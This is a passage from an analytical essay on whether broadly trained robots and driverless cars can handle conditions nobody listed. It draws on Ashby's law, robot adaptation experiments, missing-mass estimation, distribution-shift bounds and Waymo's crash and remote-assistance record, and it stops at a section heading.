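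Both stages have counterparts in Ashby's work. Reducing 17 numbers to eight exploits a constraint, because many surroundings call for the same movement. The estimate provides information about the disturbance.

In simulated tests with conditions slightly outside the training ranges, ordinary domain randomisation succeeded in 62.4 percent of trials, rapid adaptation in 73.5 percent, and a policy given the true eight numbers in 76.2 percent. Rapid adaptation, using half a second of recent experience, thus achieved about four fifths of the improvement that perfect information gave.

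Tests on the real robot compared the learned controller with the conventional one the manufacturer supplied. The robot could not cross uneven foam with the manufacturer's controller but crossed it every time with the learned one. With the manufacturer's controller, it began to sag under 8 kilograms on its back, while with the learned one it carried up to 12 kilograms, twice the largest load in training, with a high success rate. With the learned controller, it also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 percent of runs with plastic wrapped round its feet.

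Outdoors, the robot walked over sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It went down steps on a hiking trail in 70 percent of trials and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 percent. Its training had included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. The indoor tests had only about five trials each, and four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from about 28 to 99 percent. The indoor tests are therefore better evidence that such a robot can cope with unlisted ground than of how often it will succeed.

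Whether a condition counts as new depends on how one describes it. A condition can be missing from every list and still have effects that fall within the range of the training. Kumar and colleagues themselves say that the situations in training "should encompass" whatever the robot will meet. Nobody put stairs into their simulation, but for a robot that cannot see, stairs are a series of drops under its feet, and the uneven simulated ground had many drops. The glove on OpenAI's robot hand changed friction and the shape of the fingers, and friction was one of the quantities the program varied.

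A thermostat copes with unlisted causes of cooling for the same reason. Rapid adaptation extends this advantage from one variable that a designer picked to eight that training found. Designers still need to bound friction, load and unevenness, but that is a much smaller job than listing every surface on Earth. On this evidence, the premise about listing and bounding is weak for walking robots, at least where falls are tolerable. The robot still sometimes fell at sudden large drops on stairs or when rocks obstructed several legs at once.

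OpenAI's hand also adapted during use, although nobody built a separate network for estimating conditions. Its policy had a memory of recent events, and its training was so varied that no single way of moving suited every run. Akkaya and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials in which the hand repeatedly flipped the cube. The average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds from the first flip, to roughly 4 seconds. Part of the improvement came from the cube settling into a better position. But when they wiped the policy's memory partway through, flips became slower and then sped up again, which the cube's position cannot explain.

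In another test, they disabled a random joint after the tenth flip. The chance of failure jumped, then gradually declined as the policy adjusted, although the policy never did as well as with an intact hand. They also looked for signs of this adjustment in the policy's memory. After the hand had handled the cube for a few seconds, they could tell from the memory alone whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with more than 80 percent accuracy. Accuracy for mass was only 50 to 60 percent, hardly better than guessing, probably because mass has less effect when the hand turns the cube slowly.

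These results count against the claim by Provan and colleagues that only people can adapt to changing conditions. Both machines adapted within seconds to a condition that nobody had identified for them. A defender of the claim would have to narrow it to changes that training does not prepare machines for.

### Recombining what the robot already knows

Walking is one task on many surfaces, while housework involves many tasks in homes that each have their own furniture, objects and layout. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody could collect enough robot practice to cover the plausible situations in a long task such as cleaning a kitchen. The model it describes, built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, relies on combining knowledge from different sources.

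Combining skills helps because the number of possible situations grows faster than the number of skills. Suppose a robot learns to recognise 200 kinds of object and to use 15 kinds of container. It has learned 215 things, but it may face 3,000 pairings of object and container. If it can combine what it knows about objects and containers, it needs no practice with most of the pairings. If it has to learn each pairing separately, its designers must again list the pairings in advance.

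π0.5 takes in camera images and a written instruction, and produces movements. Training went as follows.

1. The engineers started from a model that had already learned from images and text on the web.
2. They trained it further on a mixture of robot movements, household scenes and web material. Only 2.4 percent of the examples in this phase showed mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from robots fixed in place, laboratory tasks, picture captions, questions about images and similar sources.
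3. They then specialised it for mobile robots in homes. People also coached the robot through chores by telling it which small step to take next.

The model first turns an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" into a smaller step such as "pick up pillow", then works out how to move the arms. Web pictures can help it recognise a pillow that no robot has handled, and practice by other robots can help it grasp the pillow.

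The housework data covered about 400 hours in around 100 homes. The engineers tested the robot in three other real homes, with ten trials per task. The robot put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and items in a drawer. Each job took about two to five minutes, and Black and colleagues describe the robot as consistently successful. The score measured the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink would score about 50 percent. That is a sensible way to measure progress at tidying up, but it would be a poor one for a task in which one missed step does serious harm.

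The engineers also tested how the variety of homes in the training data affected performance. They trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the amount of that data equal. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with more locations. On these tasks, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves.

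In the most surprising comparison, a version trained on the test homes but without the other sources of data did significantly worse than the broadly trained model, which had never seen those homes. Here broad experience helped more than exact knowledge of the place where the robot would work. A designer who prepares for listed conditions would expect the opposite.

Leaving the other robots' data out of training reduced performance on every kind of test. Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to ordinary chores, but it made the robot noticeably worse at picking out kinds of objects that were absent from the robot data. This fits the idea that web pictures supply knowledge of objects that the robot data doesn't cover.

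Only some of the robot's failures support the claim that operating conditions outnumber a system's responses. Some cabinets were physically hard for it to open, so it may have lacked an adequate response. Sometimes its own arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, so it lacked information. It also repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer while putting things away, although it could already make the right movement and only had to stop. It had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, which are the clearest case of a condition that training had not prepared it for.

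*MotorMind* (2026) takes recombination further by leaving out task-specific robot training. It gives a general-purpose model of images and language a set of simple movements, and the model chooses among them using its existing knowledge of space and objects. It does this because the performance of existing robot models is limited by the range of robot actions in their training data, so a new setting or type of robot commonly requires new demonstrations. If the approach works reliably, designers will need to supply only the basic movements, and the model will use its general knowledge to select the right ones.

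### What success at many goals implies

The household experiments do not explain why a system trained on some tasks can manage others. One explanation is that it has learned how its surroundings behave and can use that knowledge for any purpose. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, in a simplified setting, such a system must have this knowledge.

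The setting has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state *s* and action *a*, there is a fixed probability *P* that the next state will be *s′*. A *world model* approximates all these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

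An agent's failure rate *δ* measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8 and *δ* is 0.1, this agent reaches it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem says that if the agent meets this standard for all goals of up to *n* steps, somebody who can see only how it chooses its actions can work out every transition probability, with an error of at most

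√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 70 percent of the time. An observer gives the agent ten pushes and has it commit at the start to one of two ways of meeting its goal: getting more than *k* openings or getting *k* or fewer. A competent agent picks the likelier option, which is "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 and "*k* or fewer" when *k* is 7. By watching where the choice switches, the observer learns that the probability is close to 0.7. More pushes give a finer estimate, which is why the error shrinks as *n* grows.

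This result is much stronger than the good regulator theorem, which even a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy. It also supports the case for broad training. The proof requires competence at only a small set of about *n* simple goals, yet an agent with that competence contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. Training an agent on a few tasks may therefore prepare it for many others. However, the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

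Richens and colleagues also tried their method on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard. The method still recovered an accurate model on average, and the model improved as the agents became able to pursue longer goals.

The theorem's assumptions exclude much of what the design argument is about. The agent observes the whole state, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent damage such as a fatal crash. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove the requirement that the agent observe the whole state. That would bring the theorem closer to describing robots, but it would not cover a world that changes after training.

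The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. With *n* = 51 and *δ* = 0.1, it guarantees an error of at most 0.105 for an event with a probability of one half. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit is about 0.0067, more than six times the event's probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard while behaving as if the event never happened. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of that probability, the agent would need to be competent at goals of about 222,000 steps.

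Finally, the theorem concerns new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. The later paper shows that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. For example, a robot that can do any task in a familiar kitchen may still fail in one that works differently.

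### Games that come without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test set in unfamiliar environments, designed by the ARC Prize Foundation. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but receives no rules and no statement of the goal. It has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

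The designers tried hard to prevent players from relying on old solutions. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and inside versus outside. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that luck would not get anyone past the first level.

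The score compares how many moves a player needs with how many people need when they are also seeing the game for the first time. A low score can therefore reflect unnecessary moves as well as unfinished games. People could solve every environment, but as of March 2026, leading AI models scored below 1 percent.

Broad training had not given those models a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules as efficiently as people do. The foundation argues that reasoning models do well in fields that their training covered well enough and where they can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right, but that even the latest models showed limited ability to handle new fields. The figure describes only that month's models, though, and low scores on the foundation's tests have risen before. On its first test, the winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the hidden tasks,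 and an entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5 percent.

A high score would not show how unfamiliar the games were to the model that achieved it. The foundation believes that companies had, deliberately or not, trained their models on many tasks resembling its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the colours in those tests although nobody had told it what they were. Models could likewise be trained on practice games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Even so, a model that handled new games after practising on thousands of others would be doing what advocates of broad training expect.

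A high score would be good evidence against the claim that a machine can act sensibly only when somebody has told it the rules and the goal. It would be weaker evidence about robots and vehicles, because the games remove several difficulties of physical work. Nothing moves until the player does, and the score ignores thinking time, so a model can take as long as it needs, whereas a driver approaching a fog bank may have only seconds. The player sees a clear picture of the grid, whereas π0.5 could lose sight of a spill behind its own arm. The player also has an undo key. Finally, the designers removed any game that people could not solve, so a winning series of moves always exists. The games therefore test whether a system can find an adequate response, but not what happens when there is none.

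The games resemble a slow fault in an industrial plant more than a road emergency. An operator whose cooling pump has failed may have time to try something, watch the result and reconsider, which is roughly what the games require. Even during a slow fault, though, an experiment can damage the plant. A closer test would put an unlisted fault into a realistic plant simulator, keep the simulation running while the model computes its response, and count the first irreversible mistake as a failure.

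## The view that broad training still leaves conditions uncovered

Sceptics about broad training accept successes like the blind walking robot's, but argue that training only moves the boundary between the conditions a system can handle and those it can't. Designers no longer write down a response to each condition, but they still choose the data, the simulator and the rewards based on what they expect the system to meet. The robot managed stairs because it had practised on uneven ground, and its designers had chosen to make that ground uneven.

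Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently included no rain or construction zones. The gap was presumably an unintended result of decisions about when and where to film. Simulators have the same weakness. Koopman (2018) warns in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add that a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

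Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024) is that in many problems the world is far larger than the system acting in it, so the system has to approximate. On this view, even a very large model trained on a great deal of data would leave something out. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports their view that this will stay true even if computing power keeps growing exponentially, partly because more computing power also lets a system sense the world in finer detail. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which a system is limited whatever its capacity, because it is part of the world it has to deal with.

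If the hypothesis is right, every system must ignore some differences between conditions. This is harmless when the conditions a system treats alike need the same response, as Ashby's buffering shows, so the hypothesis alone does not imply that anything will go wrong. The sceptics also need to estimate how often a system will meet conditions its training did not cover.

### Estimating the chance of something new

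The *missing mass* is the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet recorded. Work on estimating it goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now use such estimates to work out how many more genomes they need to sequence.

Suppose a company logs 10,000 events from its vehicles and sorts them by kind, and 200 kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of events that belong to these kinds, 200 out of 10,000, so the next event has about a 2 percent chance of being of a kind not yet logged.

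This works because any event in the log can be treated as if it had come last. It would then have been new only if no other event in the log was of the same kind, which is true of 200 events in 10,000. The estimate can be made without a list of the missing kinds, but it doesn't identify them or show how dangerous they might be.

How fast the missing mass shrinks depends on how common the rare kinds are. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) calculates this rate for a learner that memorises the right answer for every kind it has seen and fails on every new one. Its average error rate therefore equals the expected missing mass.

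If the *k*-th most common kind of event has a frequency proportional to *k*⁻², the most common kind makes up about 61 percent of events, the second 15 percent and the third 7 percent. After *n* events, most kinds with a probability well above 1/*n* have appeared, and most with a probability well below it have not. For 10,000 events, the dividing line is near the 78th kind. The kinds beyond rank *K* have a combined probability of about 0.61/*K*, so moving the line ten times further down the ranking cuts the missing mass (the combined probability of the kinds not yet seen) to a tenth. But kinds ten times further down are a hundred times rarer, so this takes a hundred times as many events. The missing mass therefore falls in proportion to *n*^(−1/2). A fuller calculation gives 0.69 percent after 10,000 events and 0.069 percent after a million.

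Other distributions give very different rates:

| Frequency of the *k*-th commonest kind | Missing mass after *n* events | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to *k*⁻³ | Falls as *n*^(−2/3) | 32 times as much |
| Proportional to *k*⁻² | Falls as *n*^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| Proportional to *k*^(−1.5) | Falls as *n*^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
| *m* equally common kinds and no others | Falls as e^(−*n*/*m*) | About 2.3*m* more events |

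With 1,000 equally common kinds, for example, only about 0.005 percent of the missing mass remains after 10,000 events. More data can almost completely solve the problem in that case, but progress gets slower and slower when there is a heavy tail of rare kinds.

These calculations assume that events are independent draws from a world that does not change. But real events come in clusters. If a flood produces the same rare kind of event 30 times in one afternoon, that kind does not count as one seen only once. A log full of such clusters has few kinds seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate comes out too low. The world and the vehicle also change. Koopman (2025) notes in a mailing-list post (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that every software update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate previous experience.

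Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that, even if the assumptions hold, no estimator has a small error relative to the missing mass for every distribution. They construct pairs of distributions that can produce the same log, although the missing mass in one is 7/5 of that in the other. An estimate based only on the log must therefore be the same for both. However, the theorem guarantees an error of only one part in 10,000. The Good–Turing estimate also becomes reliable, given enough data, when the frequencies follow a power law such as *k*⁻², so it is most trustworthy for the heavy-tailed distributions that worry the sceptics.

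### Koopman's heavy tail

In the 2018 slides, Koopman applies this reasoning to driving. He imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a company that tests it for a billion miles and fixes everything that goes wrong. How much the testing helps depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. The number of kinds that occur exactly once is not part of his example and is added here.

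| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds that occur during testing | All of them | About 1 percent |
| Kinds that occur exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no more surprises | 1.01 million |

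Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) describes a hypothetical world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, where a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs make a self-driving car only 1 percent safer. The post concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never make such a car acceptably safe. The car would also need to cope with novelty and detect when something has surprised it.

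Test records can show which of the two worlds is the real one. Testing produces about a thousand surprises in both, but nearly all of them are one of a kind in one world and almost none are in the other. A company would therefore provide better evidence about the tail by publishing how many of its recorded surprises were one of a kind than by publishing its total mileage.

Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the slides. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, call the seemingly endless supply of improbable situations a critical bottleneck for self-driving cars. Some measurements also suggest a heavy tail. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, find that a power law describes randomness in the behaviour of both human-driven and automated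 vehicles, especially at the rare extremes. But their result concerns how vehicles behave, while the argument requires a heavy tail in the number of *kinds* of event.

A heavy tail would be a problem for methods that start from a list of hazards. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, write that industry standards emphasise reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards and assume that a person supervises the vehicle. They argue that removing the driver greatly widens what safety engineers have to consider.

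Koopman's recent essay defines edge cases in a way that weakens the argument that broad training leaves conditions uncovered. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, and says that whenever a car without defective equipment makes a mistake, it has "by definition" met one. No such mistake could then count against the claim that gaps in training cause mistakes. But a car may also choose badly in a situation that was common in its training data, because its sensor data was unclear or its rewards were wrong. To tell whether a gap in training was the cause, someone has to check how often the situation appeared in training without knowing whether the car handled it.

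### Error when conditions shift

Missing mass describes events that are absent from the log but arise under the same conditions that produced it. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which a system is used and its *training distribution*, the range and relative frequency of situations from which it learned. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on the error that can result from such a shift.

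Suppose a classifier *h* sorts road surfaces into slippery and safe. Let *S* be the training distribution and *T* the distribution of surfaces in use. Write ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) for the classifier's error rates on each. Then

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ.

- ε_S(*h*) is the error rate on situations like those in training, which developers can measure before release.
- ½*d*(*S*, *T*) measures the shift. Take any two classifiers that the learning method could have produced, and find how often they disagree on *S* and how often on *T*. The term is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair.
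- λ is the lowest total that any single available classifier can achieve by adding its error rate on *S* to its error rate on *T*. It is large when surfaces that look alike call for different answers in the two settings.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves λ. On *T*, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on *T* at most ½*d* more often than on *S*. On *S*, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½*d* gives the bound.

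An example from Koopman's essay shows what the shift term measures. A car trained only on dry and wet roads might arbitrarily treat a road that is still damp after rain as entirely dry or entirely wet. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every road in training but give opposite answers on damp ones. If 30 percent of the roads in use are damp, their rate of disagreement rises from zero in training to 30 percent in use, so ½*d* is at least 0.3. Even if a classifier's error rate in training is only 1 percent, the bound cannot rule out an error rate of 31 percent in use.

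The bound gives no guarantee if nobody knows what the shift will be. Estimating *d* requires examples of the situations in use, and estimating λ also requires the right answers for them. Without these, ½*d* may be as large as 1, and the bound then does not rule out the classifier being wrong every time. Developers can collect examples once the system is running, but by then it is already working under the new conditions. A system can still work well without a guarantee, because the bound only sets a maximum for the error. The walking robot had no such guarantee for sand and tall grass, and crossed both without a failure.

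### Identical copies fail together

A thousand cars with the same software have no more variety of response than one car. The earlier controller with twenty overlapping responses left 190 of 1,000 conditions uncovered, and any number of copies of it would leave the same 190 uncovered. If a second, different controller also missed 190 conditions, and its gaps were unrelated to the first's, both would miss only about 36 of the same conditions.

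Suppose that each of ten drivers has a 10 percent chance of lacking a response to some new condition. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their gaps are unrelated, but one in ten if they are copies of one program. An average of one driver fails in both cases, but the copies all fail together. This is worse when the harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, hundreds of cars stalled at once can block a city's ambulances, while a single stalled car blocks a lane.

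Koopman raises this problem in his essay when he remarks that a power cut, like the one in San Francisco, can confuse many driverless taxis at once and leave too few remote staff to help them. He does not measure how much the cars' gaps overlap. The comparison with people also needs care, because human operators are not fully independent either. For example, pilots who learned from the same manual may all lack the same response.

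On the other hand, one correction can reach every copy. When a human driver learns to deal with an unfamiliar kind of roadworks, other drivers don't automatically learn it too. A fleet also collects experience much faster than any individual.

A larger fleet meets more new kinds of event, even as each car becomes safer. Suppose that frequencies follow the *k*⁻² pattern and that a fleet logs 1,000 events a day. After 1,000 days, it has logged a million events. Each further event then has a 0.069 percent chance of being new, so the fleet meets about 0.7 new kinds a day. A fleet a hundred times larger has logged 100 million events in the same period. Its chance per event is ten times lower, but it logs 100,000 events a day, so it meets about seven new kinds a day. Corrections prevent repeats, but they can't help the first car to meet each kind, or any others that meet it at the same moment.

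Corrections may also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses, without success. He speculates that when a single network learns the whole task of driving, from camera images to steering, engineers have trouble finding the data that will correct one unwanted behavior.

### When new kinds resemble old ones

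Counting kinds of conditions can greatly exaggerate how much is new to a trained system. The learner in Hutter's model, which he calls a toy, memorises each kind separately, so knowing about oil on the road doesn't help it with gravel, but a trained system may treat both as slippery.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, study what happens when kinds share structure, using artificial data generated by a grammar. Each label produces a pair of hidden symbols, each hidden symbol produces a pair of visible ones, and the network must infer the label from the visible symbols. In one version, 1,250 rules generate 390,625 different inputs. If all the rules are equally common, the theory predicts that a network needs on the order of 15,625 examples to learn them, about 4 percent of the possible inputs.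 A learner that only memorised those examples would fail on the other 96 percent or so. This strongly supports the reply that a new input does not always pose a new problem.

They then made some rules much rarer than others, following a power law. On the labelling task, the error eventually fell at the same rate as in Hutter's model. With rule frequencies proportional to *k*⁻², for example, a tenfold cut in error again took a hundred times as much data. Shared structure changed how much data the network needed before this slow decline began, but not the rate of decline. The rate stayed the same because, in the cases they tested, the network had to process every part of an input correctly to label it, so a single rare rule could make the label wrong.

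When the task was to predict the next symbol, the structure of the grammar set the long-run rate of improvement, and the rarity of the rules affected only the details. Whether rare rules hold a system back therefore depends on the task. In both tasks, the training and test data came from the same grammar with the same frequencies, so the results do not show how a network would perform under a distribution shift.

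Driving sometimes resembles the labelling task, because one small detail can reverse the right action. Koopman compares two scenes that both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but a car that has learned about each separately may still respond wrongly to this combination.

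The household robot model π0.5 provides the most direct evidence from 2025 on how well training carries over to new surroundings. Its success in unfamiliar homes suggests that they have a lot in common with the homes it was trained on. But ten trials per task would probably not reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand chores, and Koopman's argument is about failures at least that rare.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that different models are converging on the same picture of reality. If so, a system trained on sufficiently varied simulations should work in the real world without further training. But as different suppliers' models converged, their remaining gaps would probably converge too, so buying from several suppliers would be less likely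 to prevent shared gaps.

### Earlier arguments from Ashby's law to artificial intelligence

Other writers have tried to show directly from Ashby's law that machines of a certain design must fall short. The brain researcher Nikolić (2015) argues in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* that conventional artificial intelligence has one mechanism for acting and one for learning, and that these two cannot produce enough variety for human life. In his view, reaching human level with realistic resources would take a third mechanism between them, which reorganises the network in less than a second.

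He estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ connections between nerve cells, each storing 4.6 bits, and concludes that without further learning it can have about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ different states. By his count, a vocabulary of 15,000 words allows about 2 × 10¹⁸ five-word sentences of the form adjective, noun, verb, adjective, noun. Since this exceeds the number of states, he infers that a network with a single acting mechanism could not tell most such sentences apart. Because people can tell them apart, he concludes that people must have the extra mechanism.

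Nikolić's arithmetic is wrong. A store of 4.6 bits has about 24 states, and he multiplies 24 by the number of connections, 10¹⁴. But the varieties of independent parts multiply together (ten two-way switches have 1,024 settings, not 20), so the correct number of states is 24 raised to the power of 10¹⁴. He does multiply varieties when he later combines his two mechanisms, and this step gives his preferred design its advantage. By the correct count, six more connections would be enough to increase the variety from 10¹⁵ to 10²² without the extra mechanism, but he claims this would take a brain weighing 15 million kilograms.

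The argument would still fail if the sum were corrected, because it also assumes that the brain needs a stored template for every input it can recognise. A pocket calculator that adds ten-digit numbers can correctly solve about 10²⁰ different problems without storing any of them. Similarly, a program with a 15,000-word vocabulary can distinguish any two five-word sentences by comparing them word by word.

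Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, use the law more cautiously, to describe how intelligent systems adapt. They call the parts of a system that stay the same over some period its core, and the parts that change its periphery. But they treat Ashby's lower bound as one that a regulator can always reach, and his nine-row table shows that it sometimes can't. They also leave out buffering, so they require a stable regulator to have more variety than the law requires.

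Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the suggestion that deep learning lacks the variety to reach human level. They also trained an image-recognition network on pictures in 10 classes, retrained it on pictures in 100 classes, and measured how the entropy of its internal weights changed. The middle layers changed most, and at least three layers hardly changed. They take this as evidence of a core and a periphery.

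Some layers of almost any network will change more than others during retraining, so by this definition nearly every network has a core. Ashby's law also concerns the variety of responses and how well they match the disturbances, not the entropy of the weights. Measuring that would have required reporting which pictures the network got right before and after the change.

Cody and colleagues make a better point when they observe that a neural network's basic operations are much the same wherever engineers use it, but that training data suited to one environment may be poor for another. This is a reason to recheck a system's training data whenever its surroundings change, and it doesn't depend on Ashby's law.

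## How often driverless cars meet conditions they cannot handle

Driverless taxis have the longest public record of trained systems working without supervision. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, had more than 3,000 of them in six American cities by February 2026, and they drove over 4 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel. Their software combines trained networks with rules and limits set by engineers, so the record reflects how the combination performs, not training alone. The record also consists mostly of crashes, so it can miss cases where a car had no good response to a condition but didn't crash.

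### What a car does when its software is uncertain

In a confusing situation, a driverless car can continue on its own, ask a remote assistant for advice, or stop. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use these assistants. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave an unusual road closure as an example of when a person's judgment helps. Interiano (2026) adds in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no assistant answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

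Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, explained the company's procedure in a letter to the senator. A car asks an assistant for advice when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if its software could confidently proceed. The car stays in control while it waits. The assistant looks at the scene, replies within seconds on average, and then takes a request from another car. The software can use or reject the advice. In the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the question before the assistant has answered.

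Waymo's assistants do tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They cannot steer or brake, and their role does not include preventing imminent collisions. A few specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 they had done this only in training. Tesla's assistants can, as a last resort, drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour.

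An assistant therefore mainly supplies information. The car must already be able to drive the suggested path, so the advice helps it choose among the responses it has. May Mobility's assistants come closer to adding a response, because they can approve a manoeuvre beyond the car's pre-approved behaviour.

### The crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with those of human drivers. The study was written by Waymo's own researchers, peer-reviewed and published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and calculated the human rates from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles driven. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2023), covered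 7.1 million miles.

According to a Human Progress summary of the research, the Waymo cars' rate of crashes with injuries was 96 percent lower at intersections, 92 percent lower for crashes with pedestrians, and 82 percent lower for crashes with cyclists.

Waymo has since published figures for longer distances, but these have not gone through peer review. McNamara's letter reports 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* reports similar reductions for pedestrians and cyclists over 170 million miles. By September 2026 the company was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

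Serious crashes are so rare that even these distances leave much uncertainty about the size of the reduction. Waymo's safety page gives a human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 27 such crashes in 127 million miles, and a 90 percent reduction would leave about three. With a count of three, the 95 percent interval for the long-run average over the same distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. By this rough calculation, the true reduction is between about 67 and 98 percent, which would be a large improvement even at the lower end.

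A fair comparison also has to use human driving in the same places. Waymo's page gives a human rate of 0.39 in San Francisco but only 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo's own San Francisco rate, 0.02, is 95 percent below the local benchmark but only 80 percent below the one for Phoenix. Minor crashes are harder to compare, because people don't report all of theirs to the police. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with careful drivers.

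Crash rates don't measure residual variety, the conditions that the cars' responses don't cover. Suppose one fleet meets an uncovered condition every 10,000 miles and crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases, while another meets one every million miles and crashes in one of every ten. Both crash in uncovered conditions once every 10 million miles, although the first fleet meets them a hundred times as often. The first fleet matches the second because it nearly always fails harmlessly, for instance by stopping. Crash rates also include crashes in conditions that the cars do cover, such as when another driver runs into a stationary taxi.

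### What companies do not publish about remote help

Requests for help would be a more direct measure, but all seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote assistants intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo also withheld the share of requests that change a car's plan, the incidents in which remote advice played a part, and the number of cars allowed per assistant. It called all of this confidential business information.

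McNamara wrote that requests per mile have fallen materially, but he gave no figures. He also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive. That is reasonable, since cars send requests even when they could have proceeded, and they usually settle the matter themselves. Counting only the requests in which a person's answer changed the car's plan would avoid this problem. If published per mile, that count would be a fairly close measure of how often the cars can't manage alone.

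Waymo said that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, or about one for every 43 cars. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the cars seldom need help, because each assistant can handle many requests. Seventy people on duty round the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for every 340 miles the fleet drives. If a request takes 30 seconds, an assistant can answer 120 an hour, so the staff could keep up with one request every 2.8 miles. The true rate is probably far lower, but the staffing figure is compatible with a request every ten miles or every thousand.

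### The San Francisco power cut

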